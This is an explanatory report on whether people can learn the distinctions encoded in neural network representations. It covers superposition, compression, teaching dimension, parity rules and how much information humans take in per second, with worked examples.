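# Can people learn what machines encode? Human access to compressed machine representations

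## What is a compressed machine representation, and what counts as access to it?

A machine representation is the internal state, usually a list of numbers, that a trained AI system uses to encode something about its input. A chess program forms one for the position on the board, and a language model forms one for each word or word fragment in a text. Training shapes these lists to help the system predict or choose well, and nobody designs them for people to read. Some systems that use them now beat every human player at chess and Go. Whether people can learn to make the same distinctions as these systems is a question for both computer science and psychology. A distinction here is a way of sorting cases that a representation makes possible.

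Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that even the people who design these systems often cannot follow the systems' reasoning except by reading the text they produce along the way.

### From an input to a list of numbers

A neural network is a chain of simple steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and applies a fixed function σ to each number in the result, giving σ(Wx + b). A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each position in the layer's output list is called a neuron, the number at that position is its activation, and the whole list is the activation vector.

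For example, if the input is (2, 1) and b is zero, a layer could have two neurons, one with weights 1 and −1 and the other with weights −1 and 1. The first neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1, and the second computes −2 + 1 = −1. ReLU keeps the 1 and turns the −1 into 0, so the activation vector is (1, 0). The first neuron's output is positive exactly when the first input number is larger than the second, so even this small layer can distinguish those inputs from others. A language model does the same kind of arithmetic with thousands of numbers per layer, and it also has layers in between that combine information from different positions in the text.

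Researchers search such vectors for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's internal states that each track one property of the input. Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A researcher can stop the model at the last word, take a weighted sum of the activations, and check whether it exceeds a threshold. If exceeding the threshold reliably predicts that the subject is plural, the weights pick out a direction for grammatical number, and the weighted sum is called a probe.

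Defining a feature is harder than finding examples. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that humans can understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding program might detect a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. They preferred the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The second definition would be especially awkward for this report because it would settle by definition whether people can learn what machines encode.

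### Lossless and lossy compression

Compression is lossless if the original can be rebuilt exactly from the shortened version, and lossy if it can't. For example, a long run of ABABAB can be shortened without loss to "repeat AB" plus a count. Rounding a column of prices to the nearest pound is lossy, because the pence can't be recovered from the rounded prices.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, a philosophical paper on compression and comprehension, use a standard two-part measure from information theory. Write L for description length, the size of the shortest statement of something in a given language. A model M compresses data D when

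L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D),

that is, when stating the model and then whatever the model fails to predict takes less room than stating the data outright. Their everyday case is an hourly weather log. Anyone who knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain can record the hour at which the rain starts and any departures from the rule, and skip the other entries. Keeping the departures makes the scheme lossless. A trained network keeps something closer to M alone, so as a record of its training data it is normally lossy.

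The same data can also be compressed for different reasons. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could have shortened the same catalogue by writing it in shorthand. Only Kepler's version predicts where Venus will be next month, because it uses regularities in how the planets move, while shorthand uses regularities in how the observations were written down. We therefore learn very little about what a machine representation has captured from knowing that it is compressed.

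### Three features in two numbers

Networks also compress by storing more features than they have dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Two dimensions can hold two features without mixing them, one in each dimension. With a third, the features' directions have to overlap, and if all three are equally important and equally common, the best arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart.

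Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give coordinates for this triangle. Suppose that the features are fur, feathers and scales in photographs of animals:

- fur points along (1/2, √3/2)
- feathers points along (1/2, −√3/2)
- scales points along (−1, 0)

Encoding a photograph means multiplying each feature's direction by that feature's strength and adding the results. A picture with fur at strength 1 and nothing else becomes (0.5, 0.87). Reading a feature back means multiplying the stored pair by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. Fur gives 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, the correct strength. Feathers gives 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, and scales also gives −1/2, although the picture contains neither. These nonzero readings for absent features are called interference.

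ReLU then sets the two negative readings to zero and leaves fur at 1. This correction works less well when more features are present.

| Features in the picture | Stored pair | Read back (fur, feathers, scales) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| fur and feathers | (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

For a photograph of a dog beside a parrot, the decoder recovers the right features at half strength. A photograph with all three features at full strength produces the same stored pair of numbers as a photograph of an empty field, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

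So the scheme helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks. A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when trained on dense data. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much carries over to large models.

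Whether superposition is lossy depends on what counts as loss. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference, and divide by the number it has. They call any ratio above 1 lossy. Three equally used features in two neurons score 1.5. But a decoder can sometimes undo the interference. In the example of the dog and the parrot, if the decoder has the extra information that at least one of the three features is absent, then (1, 0) has only one possible source, fur and feathers at full strength, and the decoder can recover it exactly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) states the rule that the compression generally loses information, but allows perfect recovery if the features are sparse enough and the projection meets certain conditions.

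A representation can have far fewer dimensions than the number of features it encodes. Levine states the classical result that if s out of m features are active at once, on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions are enough for exact recovery. For ten active features out of a million, that is about 115 dimensions times a modest constant.

The theorem assumes that the decoder already has the list of directions. Someone who opens up a trained network finds the pair (0.5, 0.87) with nothing to indicate that it means fur, so the numbers can contain all the information and still be of no use to that person. People have to infer the directions from many recorded activations, with tools such as sparse autoencoders. The classical guarantees for that inference assume well-spread combinations of features, but features in real networks tend to occur together.

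Ivanov and colleagues also warn that unpacking a representation can lose information. Some features share space only because they rarely occur together, and their example is marine biology and abstract algebra. Other features share space because they are related, like the days of the week. A model may need to keep the days' order and cycle, which splitting them into seven separate labels would lose.

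### Shorter is not the same as easier

A telephone number is easier to remember as 020 7946 0958 than as 02079460958. The two spaces make it slightly longer, but the reader has three groups to remember instead of eleven digits. A reader who recognises 020 as the code for London has even less to remember.

Logic supplies a case that runs the other way. Propositional logic studies sentences joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one sign can replace all of these connectives: A ↑ B, read as "not both A and B". Four years later Jean Nicod compressed the axioms too. With a single rule of inference, the whole of propositional logic follows from this line, which Queloz and Beckmann reprint:

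(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E))))

Few people can see what the axiom means. In ordinary connectives, it means that if A implies both B and C, then D implies D, and also, if E and B are not both true, then A and E are not both true. Even in this form, it does not look like a foundation for anything, and the usual sets of several axioms are far easier to reason with.

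Queloz and Beckmann place the problem in the second term of the two-part sum. The stroke makes the list of basic signs as short as possible, which lowers L(M), but nearly everything written with it gets longer. "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" becomes a formula with twelve letters and eleven strokes. They judge that the shorter list doesn't justify the longer formulas in everyday reasoning, though a logician studying the structure of logic itself learns something from the stroke. The everyday reasoner faces a higher execution cost, which is the mental work of applying a known rule to a new case.

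They also propose that human knowledge so often comes in short, usable forms because people have to teach it and show one another that they understand it, so they work it into principles that fit into a conversation. A network trained only to predict is under no such pressure. This is a philosophical argument, and they report no experiment for it, but it fits the Nicod case, where brevity alone produced something almost nobody can use.

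### Grades of access

A person's access to a representation can mean any of several achievements, and it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about another. Suppose a network sorts recordings of birdsong into two populations that birdwatchers cannot tell apart.

An engineer might **locate** the representation by finding a direction in the activations that separates the two populations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports a real example. DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess purely by self-play, without human games, yet researchers could read many human chess concepts off its activations with good accuracy. Levine points out that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with what the network uses. To check, researchers overwrite part of the activation with its value from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes.

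Someone might next **describe** the distinction by saying that the second note falls faster in the eastern birds. This description may be true but too vague to help sort even a single recording.

**Aided access** means drawing the distinction correctly while a tool or explanation is present. A birdwatcher has aided access if she sorts new recordings correctly with the sentence on a card or the network's reading on a screen. If she can still sort correctly without the card or screen, using recordings she has never heard, she has **unaided access**.

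These grades are not strictly ordered. With enough practice and feedback, she might learn to sort the songs by ear even if nobody, including her, can state the difference. An engineer can locate a direction perfectly without learning anything about birds.

The demand that a machine's knowledge end up in a person goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, who in 1988 set out three criteria for machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) and *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) both restate them:

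- **Weak:** the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also gives its hypotheses in symbolic form, as rules that a person could read.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches the hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

The ultra-strong criterion requires a demanding comparison. A pupil who improves after seeing the machine's rule may have improved just from seeing the examples, so the criterion counts only the improvement that the rule adds.

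The 2018 restatement differs from the others in requiring "joint performance" to improve, which a person could achieve with the rule still in hand. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ruled this out in 2018 when they made the criterion measurable. They defined a program's comprehensibility, for a given population, as the mean accuracy with which its members can use the program to classify new material "after brief study and without further sight". That last condition makes it a test of unaided access. Because the definition is relative to a population, the same program can be comprehensible to logicians and opaque to everyone else.

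Researchers still use Michie's standard. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to explanations written by language models, and scores people on how well they predict, since their own reports of understanding may be biased. Michie's strong criterion requires a symbolic hypothesis, and a list of activations is not one, so most networks meet only the weak criterion. Read literally, the standard also prevents them from being ultra-strong. But even if a machine taught by examples alone, researchers could still test whether the pupil does better than someone who had only the original data.

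### What machines know and people do not

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) represents human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap, M∩H, is the knowledge both share, H − M is the knowledge only humans have, and M − H is the knowledge only machines have. The paper credits the diagram to Been Kim and uses it to frame a study of whether chess grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero.

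Their standard example of M − H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators and proved exceptionally strong. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), criticizes most interpretability research for trying to fit M into the overlap with H by looking inside machines for concepts that people already had. The probe for plural subjects is an example of this approach, and the birdsong network would be an exception.

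This picture is oversimplified. The 2023 version treats "representational space" and "knowledge" as interchangeable, yet a network may hold information that it never uses, and a person can hear a difference in pitch without having learned that it means anything. H could also refer to what one person knows or to what people in general know. A grandmaster's H contains a great deal that a beginner's does not, so a concept may be in M − H for almost everybody and in the overlap for four people. H also changes as people learn. The clearest evidence that a distinction has become part of a person's H is that she can draw it unaided on new cases.

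## How does a limit on intake differ from a limit on learning?

Suppose the birdwatcher still cannot sort the two populations after a morning of lessons. The lessons may have gone too fast for her to take in. Or she may have taken in every word and recording without learning the distinction, in which case the same lessons at a slower pace will probably fail too.

An **intake limit** restricts how much information a person can receive and hold in a given time. A **learnability limit** restricts which distinctions a person can learn to make, however much time and teaching she gets.

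### Two bounds on what a person can end up knowing

Write Z for the machine's state, S for the display (whatever the person sees or hears of that state), and K for what she ends up knowing. R is the rate at which she takes in information, in bits per second, and T is the time she has. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Two bounds then hold:

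I(Z; K) ≤ I(Z; S)

I(Z; K) ≤ R × T

Suppose the network puts each recording into one of eight equally common groups. Naming the group takes 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. If the screen shows only a green light for groups 1 to 4 and a red light for groups 5 to 8, it carries 1 bit per recording. The birdwatcher cannot work out from a green light alone whether the recording was in group 1 or group 2, however long they think about it. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that no processing of a signal can add information about its source.

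The second bound applies even if the screen shows everything. The group numbers for a hundred recordings come to 300 bits. If they scroll past in ten seconds, a person who takes in 10 bits a second gets at most 100 bits. That isn't enough to identify the full list, because 100 bits can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities and there are 2³⁰⁰ possible lists.

Both bounds apply only to what she gains from the display. An experienced birdwatcher may already know things relevant to Z, and neither bound limits that knowledge.

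Neither bound guarantees that a reader learns anything. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information with the sender's plans. If the message is short, it also takes only a minute to read. The encrypted version satisfies both bounds, but a human reader learns nothing from it.

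Their remedy is to measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. H(Y | X) in this sense is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V achieves after seeing X, where the surprise at an outcome is −log of the probability that the predictor gave it. The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers that surprise:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

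Suppose Y is whether an attack comes tomorrow, and both answers are equally likely. With no message, a reader's average surprise is 1 bit. If the plain text lets her give 90% probability to an answer that is right 90% of the time, her average surprise falls to about 0.47 bits, so she has 0.53 usable bits. The encrypted text leaves her average surprise at 1 bit, so she has zero usable bits.

Xu and colleagues describe decryption as creating usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, says more safely that a better encoding makes existing information more usable without creating new information. The two bounds still hold for what the reader knows after decryption.

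For a human learner, V is roughly the set of hypotheses she can consider. The formula treats V as fixed, but people acquire new hypotheses. A limit on learning restricts which predictors could ever enter her V.

### A random table, a parity rule and a model on paper

A panel of 20 on/off switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and a machine could label each one yes or no.

In the first version, someone tossed a coin for every label. The table is then about a million bits long, and reading it at 10 bits a second takes about 29 hours. A person could do that in a long working week, although remembering the table would be harder. But there is no rule to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard counting argument for this. There are too few short descriptions to cover all the strings, so the chance that a random string has a description at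 least c bits shorter than itself is below 2⁻ᶜ. For c = 20, fewer than one random table in a million can be shortened by even 20 bits. A person who had memorised half the table would do no better than chance at predicting the other half.

The machine could instead use a parity rule, secretly choosing some of the switches and labeling a setting "yes" when an odd number of the chosen switches are on. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the usual definition, f_z(x) = ⟨z, x⟩, where x lists the switches as zeros and ones, z likewise marks the chosen ones, and the result depends only on whether the sum of the products is odd or even. The table has as many entries as before, but 20 bits now specify all of it, one for each switch. At 10 bits a second, hearing the rule takes two seconds, and applying it means counting a few switches.

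Finding the rule from examples is much harder, because a nearly correct rule predicts no better than guessing. Suppose the secret set has ten switches and a learner has identified nine. Her rule is wrong whenever the tenth switch is on, which is half the time, so she scores 50%. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all settings, so a learner who makes small corrections to her guess can't tell from her score whether she is getting closer.

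Somebody who already suspects a parity rule can skip the guessing. As *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* explains, each labelled example is a linear equation in which only odd and even matter, and ordinary elimination solves the system. With three switches, the examples might be:

- switches 1 and 2 on, "yes": z₁ + z₂ is odd
- switches 2 and 3 on, "no": z₂ + z₃ is even
- all three on, "yes": z₁ + z₂ + z₃ is odd

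Comparing the first and last lines gives z₃ = 0. The middle line then gives z₂ = 0, so z₁ = 1 and only switch 1 counts.

Some short rules can't be found with algebra. Cryptographers conjecture that pseudorandom generators exist. These stretch a short key into a long string that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. Finzi and colleagues conclude more generally that the same object can be random to one observer and structured to another, depending on how much each can compute.

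A third machine is a language model with a billion parameters, run by a person with pencil and paper. Producing one token, a word or word fragment, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two billion operations. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about 63 years for one token and more than eight centuries for a sentence of thirteen tokens. Just reading the parameters, at 16 bits each and 10 bits a second, would take about 51 years.

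A person could in principle compute what the model computes, since nothing here is secret and every step is school arithmetic, but this tells us almost nothing about whether anyone can learn the model's distinctions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make a similar point about researchers, who can see a network's exact computation but don't regard that as understanding it. The paper compares this to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Neuroscientists have mapped its complete wiring diagram, but the map did not give them an understanding of the worm.

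### Why twenty examples are enough for some learners

A good teacher would choose the examples instead of drawing them at random. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how much this can help. Their learner starts with a class of possible rules, one of which is the target. A teaching sequence is a list of labelled examples that only the target fits. The **teaching dimension** of the target is the length of its shortest teaching sequence, and the teaching dimension of the class is the largest for any rule in it. The sequence must work for any learner who considers only rules that fit the examples, which prevents the teacher from conveying the target through a private code, such as the order of the examples.

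For some classes, very few examples are enough. If the learner knows that the target is an upright rectangle on a grid, six examples identify it, however fine the grid is. Two are opposite corners of the rectangle, labelled "inside", and the other four are points labelled "outside", two next to each of those corners.

To teach parity on 20 switches, the teacher turns on one switch at a time, and the label is "yes" exactly when that switch belongs to the secret set. Twenty examples are therefore enough to teach any parity rule. Nineteen are too few, because nineteen equations in twenty unknowns always leave at least two solutions. Goldman and Kearns prove a general bound that gives the same figure. Suppose that for any two rules in a class C, the rule that labels an example "yes" exactly when one of the two does, but not both, is also in C. Then ⌊log₂(|C| − 1)⌋ + 1 examples are enough to teach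 any rule in C. With 2²⁰ parity rules, that is 19 + 1 = 20.

All of this assumes that the learner considers only parity rules. Suppose the secret switches are 3, 7 and 12. The twenty examples show "yes" for each of these switches alone and "no" for every other switch alone. Most people would probably conclude that the label is "yes" if *any* of the three is on. That rule fits all twenty examples, but it is wrong whenever exactly two of the three are on, which is 37.5% of all settings. A learner with no preconceptions does even worse. If she considers every table possible, she learns only one entry from each example and needs all 1,048,576 of them. A learner who considers only "any of these switches" rules will never learn the parity rule, however many examples she sees.

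Adding one rule to a class can make the class much harder to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which each rule gives "yes" for every setting except one. A single example, the exception, is enough to teach any of these rules. Suppose the class also includes the rule that gives "yes" for every setting. To teach that rule, the teacher has to go through all the settings to show that none is an exception. For the panel of switches, this raises the teaching dimension from 1 to more than a million.

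Examples may also be the wrong way to teach a rule that is short enough to state. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, studied formulas built from "and" and "or" without "not". He proved that for some reasonably short formulas of this kind, the number of examples that even the best possible teacher needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. A teacher who can write the formula down avoids this growth because the formula itself stays reasonably short.

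These numbers apply to an idealised pupil. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the classic theory covers only a learner who keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, and that the teaching dimension is infinite when no teaching sequence exists. People forget examples, drop hypotheses too early and think of new ones partway through. The theory still shows that the number of examples needed can't be determined without specifying what the pupil already considers possible.

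### Displays that hide the distinction and rules that cost too much to apply

A person can also fail because of a **display limit**, which means that what she is shown does not present the distinction in a form human senses can register. For example, a good recording of a 60-kilohertz bat call contains the whole call, but people can't hear it because human hearing stops at around 20 kilohertz. Playing the recording ten times slower lowers the call to 6 kilohertz and makes it audible. A display can also lack the information altogether, as the red and green lights did, and then changing the pitch or contrast won't restore it.

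The person with the billion-parameter model has the complete rule and can carry out each step, but carrying out all of them takes too much work. Nicod's single axiom is hard to use for the same reason. Queloz and Beckmann hold that human understanding requires a mental model small enough to store and manageable enough to work with in thought. They use the term "opaque understanding" for systems that predict very well using models too complex for people to follow.

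### Concepts people have, could learn, or could never learn

Machine concepts fall into three groups. The first contains concepts people already have, such as the plural subject, which a probe can find in a language model. The second contains concepts nobody has yet but somebody could learn. The third, which may be empty, contains concepts no one could learn.

Hewitt and colleagues are mostly interested in the middle group. They describe the chess concepts that grandmasters acquired from AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable". They propose neologisms, new words for machine concepts that would otherwise take a paragraph or a book to explain each time. They caution that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A new word is most likely to work if the concept is just beyond what the learner can already grasp. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote about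 the gap between what a pupil can do alone and what she can do with help. By that standard, a concept can be learnable for a chess champion but far out of reach for a club player.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that the last group may have members. They separate ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once stated from distinctions inside a language model for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might locate such a distinction, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it is about.

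Their definition is ambiguous, because "no adequate human concept exists" could mean that nobody has the concept today or that nobody could ever form it. Only the second meaning puts a distinction beyond learning, and failing to find a label for a feature is evidence mainly for the first. Pierucci and colleagues note that having a word is different from having a representation, and they mention that Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*) where English has one. An English speaker can still see that the sky and a navy uniform differ in colour.

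The counting argument shows that the random table almost certainly contains nothing to learn beyond its entries. We have no such proof for a feature of a trained network. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts is an empirical question. A claim that no one could learn a particular distinction therefore rests on failed attempts to teach it, and its strength depends on how good those attempts were.

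### How to tell which limit is at work

The limits differ in what relieves them.

| Limit | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | a hundred group numbers that scroll past in ten seconds | more time, smaller portions, a slower display |
| Display | a bat call above the range of hearing | moving the call into the audible range |
| Learnability | a parity rule, for someone who thinks in terms of "any of these" | new vocabulary, better examples, longer training |
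| Execution cost | a language model on paper | a tool, or a shorter rule with nearly the same answers |

More time means more seconds with the same material, while longer training means more cases with feedback, which might lead the learner to a new idea. An extra hour with each of the twenty parity examples won't help someone who is satisfied with the rule "any of the three". If she sees one further example, with switches 3 and 7 both on and the label "no", she can tell that her rule is wrong, and the word "odd" may then be enough for her to find the right one.

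A learning limit is also harder to establish than an intake limit. If extra time raises accuracy, intake was at least part of the problem. But if new words and better examples do not raise accuracy, the distinction may be unlearnable, or the teacher may not have found the right words and examples yet. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the shortest teaching sequence is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and an ideal lesson may be very hard to find even if one exists.

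The signs can sometimes mislead. Slowing down the bat recording also lowers its pitch, so an experimenter who saw people improve might mistake a display limit for an intake limit. She could check by keeping the original speed and adding pauses between the calls. Researchers can also test the two remedies separately and together. One group of learners gets twice the time, another gets a new term and better-chosen examples, a third gets both, and a fourth gets neither. If only the groups with the new material improve, lack of time was not the problem.

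### What a sound test needs

Return to the birdsong network, and suppose that a researcher wants to know whether people have learned its distinction.

She needs a **baseline** because people may already sort the recordings better than chance. If they score 58% before the lessons and 74% after, they have gained 16 points. Comparing 74% with the 50% expected from guessing would exaggerate the gain.

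She has to test them on unseen cases. Someone who memorised half of the random table would score 100% on that half and know nothing about the rest. With birds, the test should use individuals that nobody heard during training, since a pupil may recognise a familiar singer even in a new recording.

There must be **no aid present**, because the claim is that people have unaided access.

Finally, she needs a **control group taught with other material** for the same number of hours. An untaught group would be of little use, because practice, attention and growing familiarity with birdsong all raise scores. If the control group goes from 58% to 69%, the network's material accounts for only 5 of the 16 points. The right material for the control group depends on the claim she is testing. To test whether the network's explanation helps, she gives them the same labelled recordings without the explanation,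 which is Michie's comparison. To test whether the choice of recordings helps, she gives them recordings chosen at random.

A person can pass all of this and still have learned a different distinction from the network's. She may have noticed that the eastern birds sing with more traffic in the background, or picked up a good human rule that gives the same answers most of the time. The researcher should include recordings where the network's labels differ from those the obvious alternatives would give, and score the person's answers against the network's labels as well as the true ones. Queloz and Beckmann suggest another clue, arguing that an agent who understands something makes patterned errors that reflect the limits of her model, while one who doesn't understand fails erratically. A pupil who has learned the network's distinction should tend to misclassify the same birds as the network.

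### Do the two limits blend into each other?

The separation is less clean in practice than the definitions suggest, because a better code lowers the load. To someone without the idea of parity, the labels for the 20 switches are a million separate facts. To someone who has it, they are 20 bits. In both cases the time needed is at least

T ≥ L / R,

where L is the description length of the target in the learner's own language. At 10 bits a second, this gives 29 hours for one learner and two seconds for the other. An observer who watched only the first learner might report an intake limit, since she plainly ran out of time, although what she lacked was a concept.

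Sometimes a longer code helps more than the shortest one. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but one with less would do better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. The concept of a glider isn't in the rules, so the observer has one more concept to learn, but it spares her most of the calculation. A new concept can therefore reduce the computation an observer has to do, as well as her intake.

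*Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory* (Zhou, Nagy and Wu, 2024) simulated how these constraints interact. The model encoded real melodies, about 50 notes long on average, as short programs such as "go up three semitones". One limit applied to the length of a program and another to the number of candidate programs the model could consider (its search budget). Raising either limit reduced the number of wrong notes. When the model treated each melody as a new problem, extra training melodies made no difference. When it could store useful fragments in a library and reuse them, performance improved overall but then depended on the order of the melodies.

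This is a simulation, not a study of people, but it supports a modest version of the objection. What the model had learned changed how much it could do within the same limits. The limits remained separate settings, and Zhou and colleagues could change one without changing the other. Similarly, for the two learners at the switches, the concept of parity lowers L by a factor of more than 50,000 but does not change R.

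The objection has more force for measuring R. If researchers count the bits in the raw display, an expert who reads in familiar chunks seems to take in far more per second than a beginner, and training seems to raise the intake limit itself. If they count only what the expert could not have predicted, much of that advantage disappears. Researchers who report a figure for human intake therefore need to say which code they used to count the bits.

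## How much machine information can a person take in?

The switch-panel examples assumed a rate of 10 bits per second. That figure comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review published in *Neuron* in 2025. The two neuroscientists gathered measurements of typists, gamers, memory champions and laboratory volunteers, some taken in the early 1950s, and converted them all into bits per second.

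### Ten bits a second at the keyboard

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. On a keyboard with 32 keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits if all the keys were equally likely, since 2⁵ = 32. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

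Zheng and Meister's general measure is

I = H(A) − H(A | C)

Here A is what a person does in the next second, C is the task plus everything she has done so far, and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how varied her actions are, and the second removes the variation unrelated to the task. For example, the text is the same whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds, so that difference adds nothing to the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, describes the result as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can eliminate per second.

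Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, during which his hands didn't have to do anything fast. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second.

| Activity | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
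|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for whichever lamp lights up | a choice among two to ten lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Memorising a scrambled cube | 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following a talk in English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 2²²⁶ orders in 12.7 seconds | 17.7 |
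| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Naming objects after a half-second flash | about two objects, from a thousand possible nouns | 30–50 |

The highest rates are about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits a second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The table's estimate for reading, which looks the most relevant to someone reading a machine's explanations, comes from eye movements. It therefore measures how fast people move through ordinary text and is little help in judging how much of it they could use afterwards.

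Even with a generous allowance for error, a person can take in little information over a lifetime. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

### Why the eye receives so much more

Cones are the cells in the eye that register colour and detail. Zheng and Meister estimate that a cone's voltage has about 100 distinguishable levels and can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits a second. One eye has six million cones, for a total of 1.6 gigabits a second. The retina compresses this signal at least tenfold before it reaches the optic nerve, but that is still millions of times more than the typist's 10 bits a second.

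Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The figure for the cones is the most they could transmit with ideal input, including every flicker they can register. The typist's figure includes only choices that change the text. A similar drop occurs in machines. AlexNet, an early image classifier, reduces a 1.2-million-bit picture to one of 1,000 category names, which is about 10 bits.

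The rest of the gap is harder to explain. The retina processes a million points at once, yet people at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister found no convincing account of why the brain must handle such tasks serially.

The retina can therefore take in a screen full of activations, but adding more pixels will not make a viewer learn from it faster. The information has to be filtered first. For blind people, Zheng and Meister recommend having a computer name the objects and people in the scene aloud, instead of sending raw camera images into the eye through electrodes. The listener then depends on the computer to choose what to mention.

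### Speech at 39 bits a second, or 13

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found a much higher rate for speech, about 39 bits a second on average across 17 languages. They multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second. Syllables in these languages carry between 5 and 8 bits, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Natural History magazine gives figures for two of the languages. Vietnamese has 8 bits per syllable and is spoken at 5.25 syllables a second, which makes 42 bits a second. Spanish has 5 bits per syllable and is spoken at 7.7 syllables a second, which makes 38.5.

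Zheng and Meister get only 13 bits a second for spoken English because they assume a listener who can predict more. Someone who knows only which syllables are common will find most of them fairly surprising, but a listener who also follows the grammar and the topic can guess much of what is coming, so each syllable tells her less. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on human speech and animal communication, draws the same contrast, with 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and an estimate of about 13 at the level of words. The lower figure is the better guide to what a person learns from listening to an explanation in her own language.

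### Objections to the 10-bit figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the finding on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

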